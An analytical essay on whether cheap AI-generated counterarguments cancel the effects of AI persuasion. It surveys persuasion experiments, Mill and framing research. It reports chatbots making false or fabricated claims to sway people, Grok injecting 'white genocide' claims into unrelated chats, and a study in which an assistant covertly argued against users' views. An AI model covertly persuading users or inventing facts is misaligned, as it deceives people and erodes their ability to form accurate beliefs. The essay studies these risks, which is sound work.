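# Does cheap access to counterarguments neutralize AI persuasion harms?

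## The argument that cheap counterarguments cancel AI persuasion

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write a competent argument for almost any position in seconds and at almost no cost. They can also hold a conversation and answer objections for as long as the other person will listen. Researchers, AI developers and commentators have warned that campaigns, governments, companies and scammers could use these abilities to change what large numbers of people believe. One reply is that anyone can use the same abilities. A voter persuaded by a chatbot can ask that chatbot, or another, for the opposing case. If arguments for every side are equally cheap, their effects may cancel out and leave the public no worse off than before.

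The worry about AI persuasion is older than capable chatbots. The computer engineer Wei Dai imagined a system that would take "any conclusion that you want to argue" and an intended audience, and return the most convincing arguments. Dai thought people could then hardly join a discussion without risking their values. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Persuasion Tools* (2020) starts from that passage. Something close to Dai's system now exists. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found AI more persuasive in typed conversation than elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers, and they expect a "surfeit of skilled advocacy".

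Persuasion here means changing someone's belief, attitude or choice by communication, whether the content is true or false. Manipulation is persuasion that works by misrepresenting facts or exploiting biases. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, contrast it with rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. They concede that the two are hard to separate in practice, since a fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and shame the client's body in the same session. Rational persuasion can also cause harm. Someone persuaded by sound reasons to give a child a nutritious meal may not know that the child is allergic to an ingredient. A counterargument can prevent that harm by supplying the missing fact, but it can do much less about shame.

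### The premises

Spelled out, the optimistic argument runs as follows.

1. AI makes arguments cheap for every side, so that arguments for and against any claim are equally easy to obtain. This is symmetric access.
2. A person who has heard one side can ask for the other at any time.
3. Opposing arguments offset each other in someone who hears both.
4. Where one side does come out ahead, it is the side with the better support.

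It follows, if all four hold, that cheap AI persuasion does little lasting harm and may leave people better informed.

Tom Stafford (2025) makes this argument in *Language models are persuasive*, commenting on two large experiments in which chatbots persuaded people mainly with facts and evidence, while psychological techniques and tailoring to the individual added little. He found this reassuring because persuaders who depend on evidence have to work with the same facts as everybody else, so the advantage should lie with the case that best fits the truth. He also argues that anyone persuaded in one direction will probably meet persuasion in the other, especially during an election, and that whatever led them to their old belief is still there to pull them back. He expects people to learn to distrust models that lie, and points out that books full of lies have existed for centuries without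 making books irresistibly persuasive.

The distrust part of the argument holds only if listeners, or somebody they trust, notice the lies. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, listeners mostly did not. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Fact-checkers and the press might still catch a dishonest model, and Stafford counts on such institutions, but they correct lies more slowly than a listener who becomes suspicious during the conversation.

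### Mill's conditions

In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of the idea that open argument corrects error. He asked why human opinion is not in a worse state, given how few people can judge any difficult question, and answered that people can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience. He argued that we may rely on human judgement only while the means of correcting it are constantly at hand. An assistant that will argue the other side on request seems to provide such a means.

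Mill required more than the optimist does. He wrote that facts and arguments, "to produce any effect on the mind, must be brought before ...", so making them available to anyone who asks is not enough. He saw hope when people are *forced* to listen to both sides, and expected errors to harden into prejudices when they attend to only one. He also wanted people to hear the opposing case from those who believe it and do their utmost for it, rather than as a summary from their own teachers with the refutation attached. A chatbot may not count as a believer, but Mill allowed a substitute. Where an important truth has no real opponents, he thought people should imagine some and give them the strongest case a devil's advocate could devise. A language model can fill that role if it argues in earnest.

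Mill also did not think that discussion converts partisans. He admitted that the freest discussion often makes sectarian feeling worse, because people reject a truth more violently when an opponent proclaims it. The benefit goes to the "calmer and more disinterested bystander". He thought it sentimental to believe that truth has an inherent power to prevail against persecution. Its real advantage, he thought, is that if one age suppresses a true opinion, somebody in a later age will probably rediscover it, though this is little help to a person who votes next week.

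Mill also hoped that hearing both sides would do more than return people to their original views. He thought rival doctrines most often share the truth between them, so a person who hears both well should end up with a new view.

### Symmetric and asymmetric weapons

Scott Alexander's *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017) distinguishes ways of winning a dispute that favour the truth from ways that don't. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, was answering writers who had concluded from Brexit and Donald Trump's election that facts do not work and that stories and emotional appeals might. He objected that stories and emotional appeals are symmetric weapons, which work as well for people who are wrong as for people who are right. Violence, rhetoric and documentary film are also symmetric. A health institute can film a smoker who got lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man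 who got cancer from asbestos and was saved by tobacco-funded research. If both sides have good film-makers, each wins some of the time and smoking rates don't change. Alexander argues that people who have only symmetric weapons can at best hope "to win by coincidence". He considers logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right.

Alexander presents the tobacco example, in which opposing messages offset each other perfectly, as a failure. An optimist who relies on offsetting alone is promising the same stalemate.

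Debate favors the truth only under ideal conditions, and Alexander doubts that they ever occur. At a minimum, he wants two people who talk to each other, both chose to be there, respect each other, accept that they might be wrong, have no audience to impress, and keep to an agreed question. A conversation with a chatbot meets several of these conditions, since it is private and two-way. But a chatbot instructed to persuade the user is not open to being wrong, however polite it is. Alexander also complained that debate does not scale, because it has to happen one person at a time. Conversational AI removes that limit for anyone who uses it to persuade, honestly or not.

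*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that the models could promote both truth and falsehood. A corrective conversation reversed the conspiracy beliefs that the AI had just induced, which is good evidence that counterarguments can offset the harm for people who receive them. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information also sharply reduced its ability to promote the conspiracies. But truth's advantage in that result came from a restriction on the model, which a propagandist has no reason to adopt. Experiments on debate and on single persuaders can test how much advantage truth has without that restriction.

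### Whether defences keep pace

Before there was much evidence, writers on AI risk argued about whether defences would improve as fast as persuasion. Kokotajlo expected both to improve gradually, with a real but not massive net decline in how well societies reason together. He thought attackers would gain because old-style propagandists learned slowly from noisy signals, while an AI system can learn constantly from a whole population. If every ideology had equally powerful tools, the balance among them might not change, but he expected the tools to be unevenly spread. He thought it possible but improbable that truth would prevail once every side had argument-making software, because two decades of widespread internet use had not produced that result. This might still happen in some domains with the right rules of debate.

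The internet is a loose analogy for AI because it changed many things at once, and for most of the internet era nobody could get a patient, tailored case for the other side just by asking.

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), AI safety researcher Beth Barnes argued that it is easier to train a model to persuade than to explain things correctly. To train a model to persuade, a developer need only ask people after a chat whether they have changed their minds. Barnes calculated that $100 million, at $20 an hour, would buy about 30 million ten-minute conversations. Training a model to explain things correctly requires experts to check the explanations, and experts are slower and more expensive. If that is right, correct arguments can remain comparatively expensive even when arguments in general become cheap for every side.

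Barnes also suspected a "point of no return", after which whoever controls the persuasive systems could co-opt any effort to make AI truthful. On this account, people who had adopted truth-tracking assistants or filters by then would be protected, but others might choose a filter on the advice of the system it was meant to guard against.

Barnes also gave reasons for doubt. Human ancestors presumably faced strong selection both for manipulating others and for resisting manipulation, so easy ways to manipulate people should be scarce, and brief attempts at political persuasion had shown small effects. She gave only a 15% chance that highly competent persuasion would arrive at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning, and described her numbers as very made-up. Later evidence has weakened her doubts about short interactions more than her other doubts. When AI beat the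 debaters studied by Hackenburg and colleagues, the conversations typically lasted about 15 minutes.

Low prices do not guarantee equal access either. Robin McKenna, in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, fears that a few powerful actors will come to dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments people draw on when they discuss moral and political questions. Hackenburg and colleagues add that even equal access among users would leave power with the companies that build the models, since they can decide which positions a model will argue for. They also say that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots campaigners compete with richer rivals. Whether AI will concentrate persuasive power or spread it more widely remains an open question.

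### Cancellation and correction

If all these difficulties disappeared and every message met an equal and opposite one, average opinion would return to where it was before anyone heard either. This outcome is cancellation. It differs from correction, which leaves beliefs more accurate.

In a hypothetical town, residents rate two claims from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The true claim is that a new vaccine is safe, and the false one is that officials hid a chemical leak. Residents initially rate both at 40, and AI persuaders raise each rating by 20 points. The error in the table is the average of the true claim's distance from 100 and the false claim's distance from 0.

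| Situation | True claim | False claim | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any persuasion | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| After AI argues for both claims | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| After full cancellation | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| After counterarguments undo only the false persuasion | 60 | 40 | 40 |

Full cancellation removes 20 points of false belief and 20 points of true belief, so the town is no better informed than it was under unopposed persuasion. The exact tie comes from assuming equal amounts of true and false persuasion. Cancelling all AI persuasion is a gain if most of it is false and a loss if most of it is true. Some AI persuasion is useful. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* notes that chatbots have reduced both belief in conspiracy theories and scepticism about vaccines and climate change, and El-Sayed and colleagues point to people who willingly seek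 persuasion from coaching and weight-management services.

Cancellation can also leave average opinion unchanged while giving people less reason to trust their beliefs. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, in *Philosophy & Technology*, argues that an abundance of highly persuasive AI arguments weakens the justification for any belief people form through argument. Philosophers call this undercutting defeat. Someone who learns that a thermometer is broken loses the reason to trust its reading, without gaining a reason to think the room is colder than it shows. Similarly, if an AI system can make a compelling case for anything, a compelling case is little evidence that its conclusion is true. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, are concerned with harm to humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs and reason well. By that standard, returning opinion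 to where it started is not a full remedy.

### A formula for what remains

Cancellation at least lends itself to simple accounting. Let *e* be the share of a population exposed to a persuasive message and *d* the average shift in an exposed person, in points on a 100-point scale. Let *h* be the reach of the counterargument, meaning the share of persuaded people who also meet it, and *k* its offset, the fraction of the shift that it undoes in a person who meets it. Exposed people who never meet the counterargument, a share 1 − *h*, keep the whole shift. Those who do meet it keep a fraction 1 − *k*. Adding the two groups gives (1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *k*), which simplifies to 1 − *hk*, and so:

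**average remaining shift = *e* × *d* × (1 − *h* × *k*)**

If a message reaches everyone (*e* = 1) and moves them 10 points (*d* = 10), a perfect counterargument (*k* = 1) that only a tenth of people meet (*h* = 0.1) still leaves an average shift of 9 points. A mediocre one that undoes half the shift (*k* = 0.5) but reaches nine people in ten (*h* = 0.9) leaves 5.5. The share of the shift removed is *h* × *k*, so it stays small if either is close to zero. The average shift falls to zero only if everyone meets a counterargument that undoes all of it, or if the counterargument pushes people far enough past their starting point (*k* above 1) to make up for those it misses. A counterargument that backfires has a negative *k* and adds to the original shift.

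Cheap AI can also raise *e*, which the optimistic argument tends to leave out. If a campaign with human persuaders reaches a fifth of the public, moves those people 10 points and meets no reply, the average shift across the public is 2 points. If AI lets the campaign reach three fifths of the public, and counterarguments undo half of the effect (*h* × *k* = 0.5), the average shift still rises to 3 points.

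All these values are illustrations, not estimates. The formula has no term for whether the message was true, so it measures how much of the persuasion is cancelled but not whether people's beliefs become more accurate. It also assumes that the people who see the counterargument are typical of everyone the message persuaded, which is wrong if the people who look for opposing arguments are those the message moved least.

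## How much AI persuasion there is to offset

Using the formula requires values for *d*, the average shift in someone who encounters a persuasive message, and *e*, the share of people who encounter one. Researchers have measured *d* many times, usually by paying people to talk with a chatbot that tries to change their minds. Evidence on *e* is newer and more limited, but it suggests that AI persuades far fewer people in daily life than one might expect from these paid conversations.

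### What one conversation does

The largest experiments on *d* are the three in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. They are among the experiments that reassured Stafford. In total, 76,977 UK adults exchanged messages with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model that argued for a fixed position, and then rated the statement again. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations averaged nine minutes, although participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid.

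The average persuasive conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points. Part of that effect comes from the conversation itself, since reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points and a conversation with the same model moved them about 9. However, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive and tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The UK experiments are probably the better guide, because they had far more participants than is usual in this research and found conversation more persuasive with two different models.

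The researchers also looked for ways to make the models more persuasive. Larger models were slightly more persuasive, and a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart.

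In one method, the researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the listener. At every turn the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to move the listener most. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that openly available models achieved without it. Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and it made a small open model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, then a leading commercial system. A group with little money could therefore build a model that is good at persuading people, or one that is good at rebutting persuasion.

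The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques with a good reputation among campaigners did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal experience. Giving the model information about the individual added less than half a point.

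### More claims, less accuracy

The most persuasive methods all made the models state more facts, or things that sounded like facts. Across the different instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions tested, and 75% among commercial models.

Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to argue with information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The newer version was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower. The reward model also made the open models slightly less accurate.

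Inaccuracy itself does not appear to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. After accounting for the total number of claims, they found no sign that inaccurate ones had any extra effect. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that Rand suspects a model pushed for more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts making things up.

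The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the best model, training and instructions. A persuader with all three would move people 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points if they had started out opposed. It would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average persuader in the experiments made 5.6, 16% of them inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one, and about 16 accurate claims instead of about five.

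These results partly support Stafford's optimism, since most of what even the strongest persuader said was true. But a counterargument to such a persuader has to find the seven false claims among the 22 and also supply what the true ones leave out, because, as Rand also points out, accurate claims can mislead by omission.

### Voters in three countries

People's opinions about presidential candidates are usually firmer than their opinions about policies. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (*Nature*, December 2025), tested AI persuasion about candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, held two months before the 2024 election, 2,306 people talked with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. On a scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump), the two groups ended up 2.9 points apart.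 That gap combines movement in both directions, so a model moved people toward its candidate by about 1.4 points on average.

In Canada and Poland, before the national elections of 2025, the gap was about 10 points, or about 5 in each direction. It shrank by more than half when the researchers told the models to avoid facts and evidence. A smaller American experiment tested a Massachusetts ballot question on legalising psychedelic drugs, which few people had thought much about. Among the 193 participants without extreme views, those who talked with a model arguing for a yes vote ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those who talked with one arguing for a no vote. So *d* ranged from little more than a point for a famous pair of candidates to about 11 points for an unfamiliar proposal.

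In all three countries, models supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that this happened even though the researchers had instructed the models to stick to facts. Easily available arguments for both sides may therefore differ in quality, even when nobody intends it.

The researchers contacted participants again more than a month after the American conversations. They compared each person's change by then with the same person's change just after the conversation, and estimated that about a third of the effect remained. The estimate would be a quarter if everyone who failed to return had lost the whole effect. A direct comparison of the two groups gave a similar figure, 26%, but with so much uncertainty that the true figure could be zero. The UK experiments make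 persistence more credible, since 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

### AI against expert persuaders

These experiments did not show whether a skilled person could have done the same. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in 2026 by comparing AI with expert persuaders. They offered the humans prizes of up to £1,000, let 56 elite debaters choose the issues, and paid the debaters for about eight hours of research. They later invited 43 of the debaters back for another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations.

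| Persuader | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13–14 |

The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced nearly 300 words almost at once. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. A person rebutting an AI in a typed conversation is at the same disadvantage, so the optimist is right to rely on other AI systems for rebuttals.

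The AI was also better than human canvassers at persuading people to donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking with canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while talking with the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

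Most of the change in opinion later disappeared without any organised reply. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen by about 85%, from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But this decline comes too late to protect someone who votes, donates or pays a scammer the day after the conversation.

### Getting people into the conversation

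All these figures describe paid research participants. The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps in 1992: a person must *receive* a message and then *accept* it. In the formula, *e* describes the first step and *d* the second. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to measure both steps and estimate their cost in money.

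Researchers first tested acceptance, or how much a message changes the views of people who receive it. Some participants talked with a chatbot that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher made the same case. Support rose by about 13 percentage points in both groups, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later. In a second experiment, on three issues, real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds were as persuasive as the chatbot. The chatbots ran on Claude models from 2024 and early 2025, so newer models might be more persuasive than the advertisements or video.

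A campaign can buy an advertisement that viewers cannot skip, but people have to agree to a conversation with a chatbot. Chen and colleagues recruited people for these conversations in three ways. They calculated the cost per persuaded voter by dividing the cost of a conversation by the lasting effect of 5 percentage points, which equals one persuaded voter for every 20 conversations.

- Unpaid recruitment through advertisements on Meta's platforms cost $3.68 per conversation, or $74 per persuaded voter.
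- The same method with a $1 payment to each participant cost $2.64 per conversation, or $53 per persuaded voter.
- Recruitment through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, cost $2.39 per conversation, or $48 per persuaded voter.

They estimated that video advertisements cost about $100 per persuaded voter. They asked 12 experts how much of the effect from a survey experiment would remain in the real world and used the lowest answer, 1%. That leaves an effect of 0.05 percentage points, or one persuaded voter for every 2,000 views, which together cost about $100.

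The comparison heavily favours the chatbot, as Chen and colleagues partly acknowledge, because they assumed it would be as persuasive outside the survey as in it. The median expert thought that 14% of an advertisement's effect would carry over. At that rate, an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than a chatbot conversation. The prices therefore do not show that AI persuasion is cheaper.

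Of 8,253 people who saw the offer of $1 for a conversation, 73 had one in which they wrote at least two messages, so *e* is about 0.009. Even if each of those conversations moved support by the full 5 points, the average shift among everyone who saw the offer would be about 0.04 points.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

The company behind a popular chatbot can try to persuade its existing users without recruiting anyone. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A company could do something similar more subtly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service to test how well that would work.

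The researchers recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who first used the service for four weeks to get to know and trust it. The researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each user's existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody. It was instructed to mention the policy only in passing, at most once per relevant conversation, and only when a topic such as jobs or personal finance offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant, and at the end one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view. The researchers paid everyone to have at least ten conversations a week.

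Velez and colleagues expected the covert argument to reach almost everyone, but after five weeks it had reached a third of the group. They then added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. By the end, 60% of the group had had at least one conversation that mentioned basic income. The assistant had raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations.

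The table compares the effects, all of which were toward the position argued for. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers differ.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert argument | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

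The covert effect only just passed the usual test for a real difference, and the one-point change in support did not pass it.

Low exposure explains only part of the gap between the two columns. The covert instruction raised the share of people who met an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If those additional people had all moved as far as people did after the overt conversation (0.36 standard deviations), the average shift would have been about 0.18 (0.51 × 0.36). The actual shift was 0.034, or 0.068 for each person reached. So low exposure cut the effect by about half, and the weaker message cut the remainder by about four fifths.

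The overt conversation moved people about 12 points when converted to a 100-point scale, which is consistent with the other experiments. For the covert argument, *e* was about 0.5 and *d* was about 2.4, which gives an average shift of 1.2 points.

The same two models moved opinion on basic income more when they argued openly, by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in a separate paid survey. The difference probably comes from how the arguments were delivered. A covert conversation had a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the overt one. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

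Users were also more likely than people who had the ordinary assistant to say that the service was biased and was trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The differences were small, about an eighth of a standard deviation, and users did not use the service any less during the study. Still, for a company with competitors, this is a drawback to weigh against a very small gain in influence.

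### How far the field result reaches

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because people seldom have the kind of conversation that persuades. They cite Anthropic's analysis of American conversations with its AI model, Claude, in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, so a person who has ten conversations a week would discuss an election about once every 20 weeks on average. About 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. Some people bring up politics far more often than average, but they are probably also the hardest to persuade.

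This was one experiment on one obscure issue, but that limitation matters less than it seems because the researchers chose basic income to make persuasion easy. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians of both parties have supported similar ideas, and it comes up naturally when people talk about money or work. Only 0.3% of conversations on the service concerned immigration, and 0.04% concerned abortion. A covert persuader would have fewer chances to bring up those subjects, and users would be harder to persuade.

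A better objection is that the researchers delivered the persuasion cautiously. They changed only the assistant's standing instructions. They did not use post-training, which made such a difference in the UK experiments, or have the assistant draw on slanted sources. A company or government less worried about discovery could have its assistant argue at greater length and more often. Velez and colleagues answer that this would be easier to detect for users and for outside auditors who regularly put the same questions to a chatbot. That answer depends on somebody running the audits and on users having another service to turn to.

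The experiment also provides little evidence about persuasion outside general-purpose assistants. Campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters, and nobody has measured what share of people reply and keep talking. The 12-point effect of the overt conversation is a better estimate than the 1.2-point average for someone who has a long conversation about a coming vote, whether by choice or because a persuader contacted them. AI persuasion currently seems to have a large effect on few people and a very small effect on many. Even the small effect can be harmful, since a shift of one percentage point can decide a close election.

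### Compared with what

How much harm AI persuasion does also depends on what it replaces. Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that a chatbot's effect is always relative to what people would otherwise have read or done. Medical researchers likewise compare a new drug with the existing treatment, because a drug that beats a placebo may still be worse than what patients already take.

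How much AI adds to political persuasion depends on what it replaces, which might be an advertisement, an email, a canvasser at the door or nothing at all. If a campaign replaces a written message with a conversation with GPT-4o, the UK experiments suggest that AI adds about 3 points to the 6 that the message would have achieved anyway. If the campaign would not otherwise have contacted the person, AI adds all 9.

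The same reasoning applies to accuracy. Tappin, who worked on both of the Hackenburg studies, points out that ordinary political advertising is full of spin and selective evidence. A chatbot that gets a fifth of its facts wrong might be better or worse than the leaflet it replaces. In the comparison with expert persuaders, some models were more accurate on average than the humans and others were much less accurate. Tappin also describes experiments in which people looked into crime rates and vaccine safety. People who asked ChatGPT and people who searched the web ended up with about equally accurate beliefs, and both groups were more accurate than people who looked up nothing.

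If the aim is to leave people no worse off than they would have been without AI, Tappin's argument implies that a counterargument has to offset only the difference between the AI's persuasive effect and that of whatever it replaced. If the aim is accurate beliefs, the counterargument also has to offset the effect that the replaced material, such as a leaflet, would have had.

### Attention for the reply

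Tappin considers attention the main obstacle to mass persuasion, since people are busy and most are not very interested in politics. Hackenburg and colleagues made a similar point in 2025, noting that long conversations full of information persuade best but that it is unclear whether people will put up with them unpaid. Limited attention is a fair reason for optimism about *e*, but also a reason for pessimism about *h*, the share of persuaded people who meet a counterargument, because a rebuttal competes for the same attention. If fewer than one person in a hundred accepts a dollar to discuss politics with a chatbot, there is little reason to expect many to seek out a second, unpaid conversation to hear the other side.

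Unrequested rebuttals face the same difficulty as the covert assistant. Suppose an overt conversation has moved a group by 12 points, and their usual assistants later mention the opposing case whenever a natural opening arises. If those mentions work as they did in the basic income experiment, they reach about half of the group (*h* = 0.5) and have about a fifth of the effect of a full conversation on the people they reach (*k* = 0.2). They would then remove a tenth of the shift, leaving 10.8 of the 12 points.

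## What happens when people hear both sides

A brief mention of the opposing case undoes little of the effect of a full conversation. A fairer test of counterarguments would give every persuaded person a complete reply. Then *h* is 1, and how much persuasion remains depends only on *k*, the fraction of the shift that the reply undoes. Stafford expects elections to come close to giving everyone such a reply. Political scientists ran experiments of this kind with short written messages years before capable chatbots existed.

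### Frames and their strength

The messages in those experiments were frames. A frame presents an issue by stressing one consideration over others. A city's plan to limit new building can appear as a way to save open land or as a burden on the local economy, and both descriptions may be accurate. Researchers often write a person's attitude as a weighted sum:

**attitude = *v*₁*w*₁ + *v*₂*w*₂ + …**

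Each *v* is how good or bad the plan looks on one consideration, and each *w* is the weight the person gives that consideration. The weights add up to 1. Suppose someone scores the building limit at +5 for open land and −5 for the economy, and gives each a weight of 0.5. Their attitude is 0. A message about vanishing countryside raises the weight on open land to 0.8 and lowers the weight on the economy to 0.2, so their attitude becomes 3 (5 × 0.8 − 5 × 0.2). An equally effective message about jobs and house prices restores the original weights, and their attitude returns to 0.

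A frame is strong if its audience finds it persuasive, which researchers usually check beforehand by asking a separate group of people to rate it. A strong frame is not necessarily accurate, and a frightening exaggeration can be stronger than a careful, accurate point. If two strong frames cancel each other out, that does not show that the two sides had equally good cases.

### Both sides in one sitting

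In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) tested how competing frames affect opinion. They asked adults and college students about managing urban growth and about an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Some participants read one side and others read both. The researchers also varied how strong the frames were and how often participants saw them. Saving open land was a strong argument for the urban growth proposal, and economic cost was a strong argument against it. A weaker argument against it was that voters were not competent to decide such a question.

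A strong frame moved opinion when it was unopposed. When participants read strong frames from both sides, the effects largely cancelled out, and opinion ended up near that of people who had read neither. Weak frames had much less effect, and repeating a weak frame did not make it as effective as a strong one. Sometimes a weak frame helped the other side, perhaps because readers took a poor argument as a sign that no better one existed. Chong and Druckman concluded that the quality of frames matters more than how often people hear them, and that competition changes the influence of framing but does not eliminate it.

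This is encouraging for anyone replying to a richer opponent, since a good answer heard once can hold up against a message heard several times, at least within one sitting. But an assistant that gives a weak version of the opposing case could leave the listener more convinced of the original message than before, which would make *k* negative.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human persuaders, and their results give a rough idea of how much a persuader's strength matters. The AI moved people by 12.9 points. If opposing effects simply subtract, the net shift depends on who replies to the AI.

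| Who replies to the AI | Effect of the reply alone, in points | Offset (*k*) | Shift that remains, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen member of the public | 4.7 | 0.36 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvasser | 6.9 | 0.53 | 6.0 |
| Elite debater | 8.3 | 0.64 | 4.6 |
| Elite debater after coaching | 9.7 | 0.75 | 3.2 |
| The same AI | 12.9 | 1 | 0 |

Nobody in that study heard two persuaders, so the last two columns are calculations rather than observed results. They probably overstate the effect of the weaker repliers, since weak frames achieved little against strong ones in the 2007 research. They may understate the effect of the stronger repliers. In the 2025 UK experiments, people who initially opposed a position moved further toward it than the average participant did, and someone an AI has just persuaded is now more opposed to the replier's position.

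Framing experiments also differ from AI persuasion because a frame mostly changes how much weight people give each consideration, while AI persuades largely by supplying claims, many of them new to the listener and some of them false. These claims change how well the plan seems to do on each consideration. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells someone that the building limit will double rents, and a second chatbot replies with a good case for open countryside. The person's overall attitude may return to where it was while they still believe rents will double. To correct that belief, the reply would have to address the claim about rents directly.

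### Days or weeks apart

Outside a laboratory, people seldom hear both sides at once. A voter may talk with a campaign's chatbot in September and hear the other side in October. In *Dynamic Public Opinion*, Chong and Druckman (2010) varied the order and timing of competing messages in two experiments. One concerned the Patriot Act, the American law that expanded surveillance after the September 11, 2001, attacks.

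Opposing messages that arrived at the same time neutralised each other, as they had in the earlier study. When days or weeks separated them, most people gave more weight to the latest message, because the effect of the first had faded.

The decay of AI persuasion suggests how large that difference could be. Suppose two chatbots argue opposite sides a month apart, and each moves the listener 10 points. If 40% of the first effect is left after a month, roughly as Hackenburg and colleagues found in the UK experiments, the listener is 4 points toward the first side when the second conversation begins and 6 points toward the second side when it ends. In the formula, *k* is 2.5, because the second conversation moves the listener 10 points when only 4 remain to be undone. Both effects would keep fading, and after enough months the listener would be close to the starting point. But someone who votes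 the day after the second conversation would still lean toward the second side.

In a 2010 study, people who judged messages as they received them had more stable attitudes and gave more weight to what they had heard first. Most others seem to have formed their opinions when asked, from whatever they could still remember, which favours recent messages. To persuade the first group, a later reply has to overcome a judgement they have already made and can recall without the arguments behind it.

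If a population contains both kinds of people, the shifts can cancel out on average even though hardly anyone returns to their starting point. In the example of the two chatbots, suppose half the listeners end up 6 points toward the second side. The other half move 10 points toward the first side and only 4 points back after the reply, so they end up 6 points toward the first side. Average opinion has not changed, so a poll would show no effect of AI persuasion, although everyone's opinion now depends on which of two companies or campaigns reached them first.

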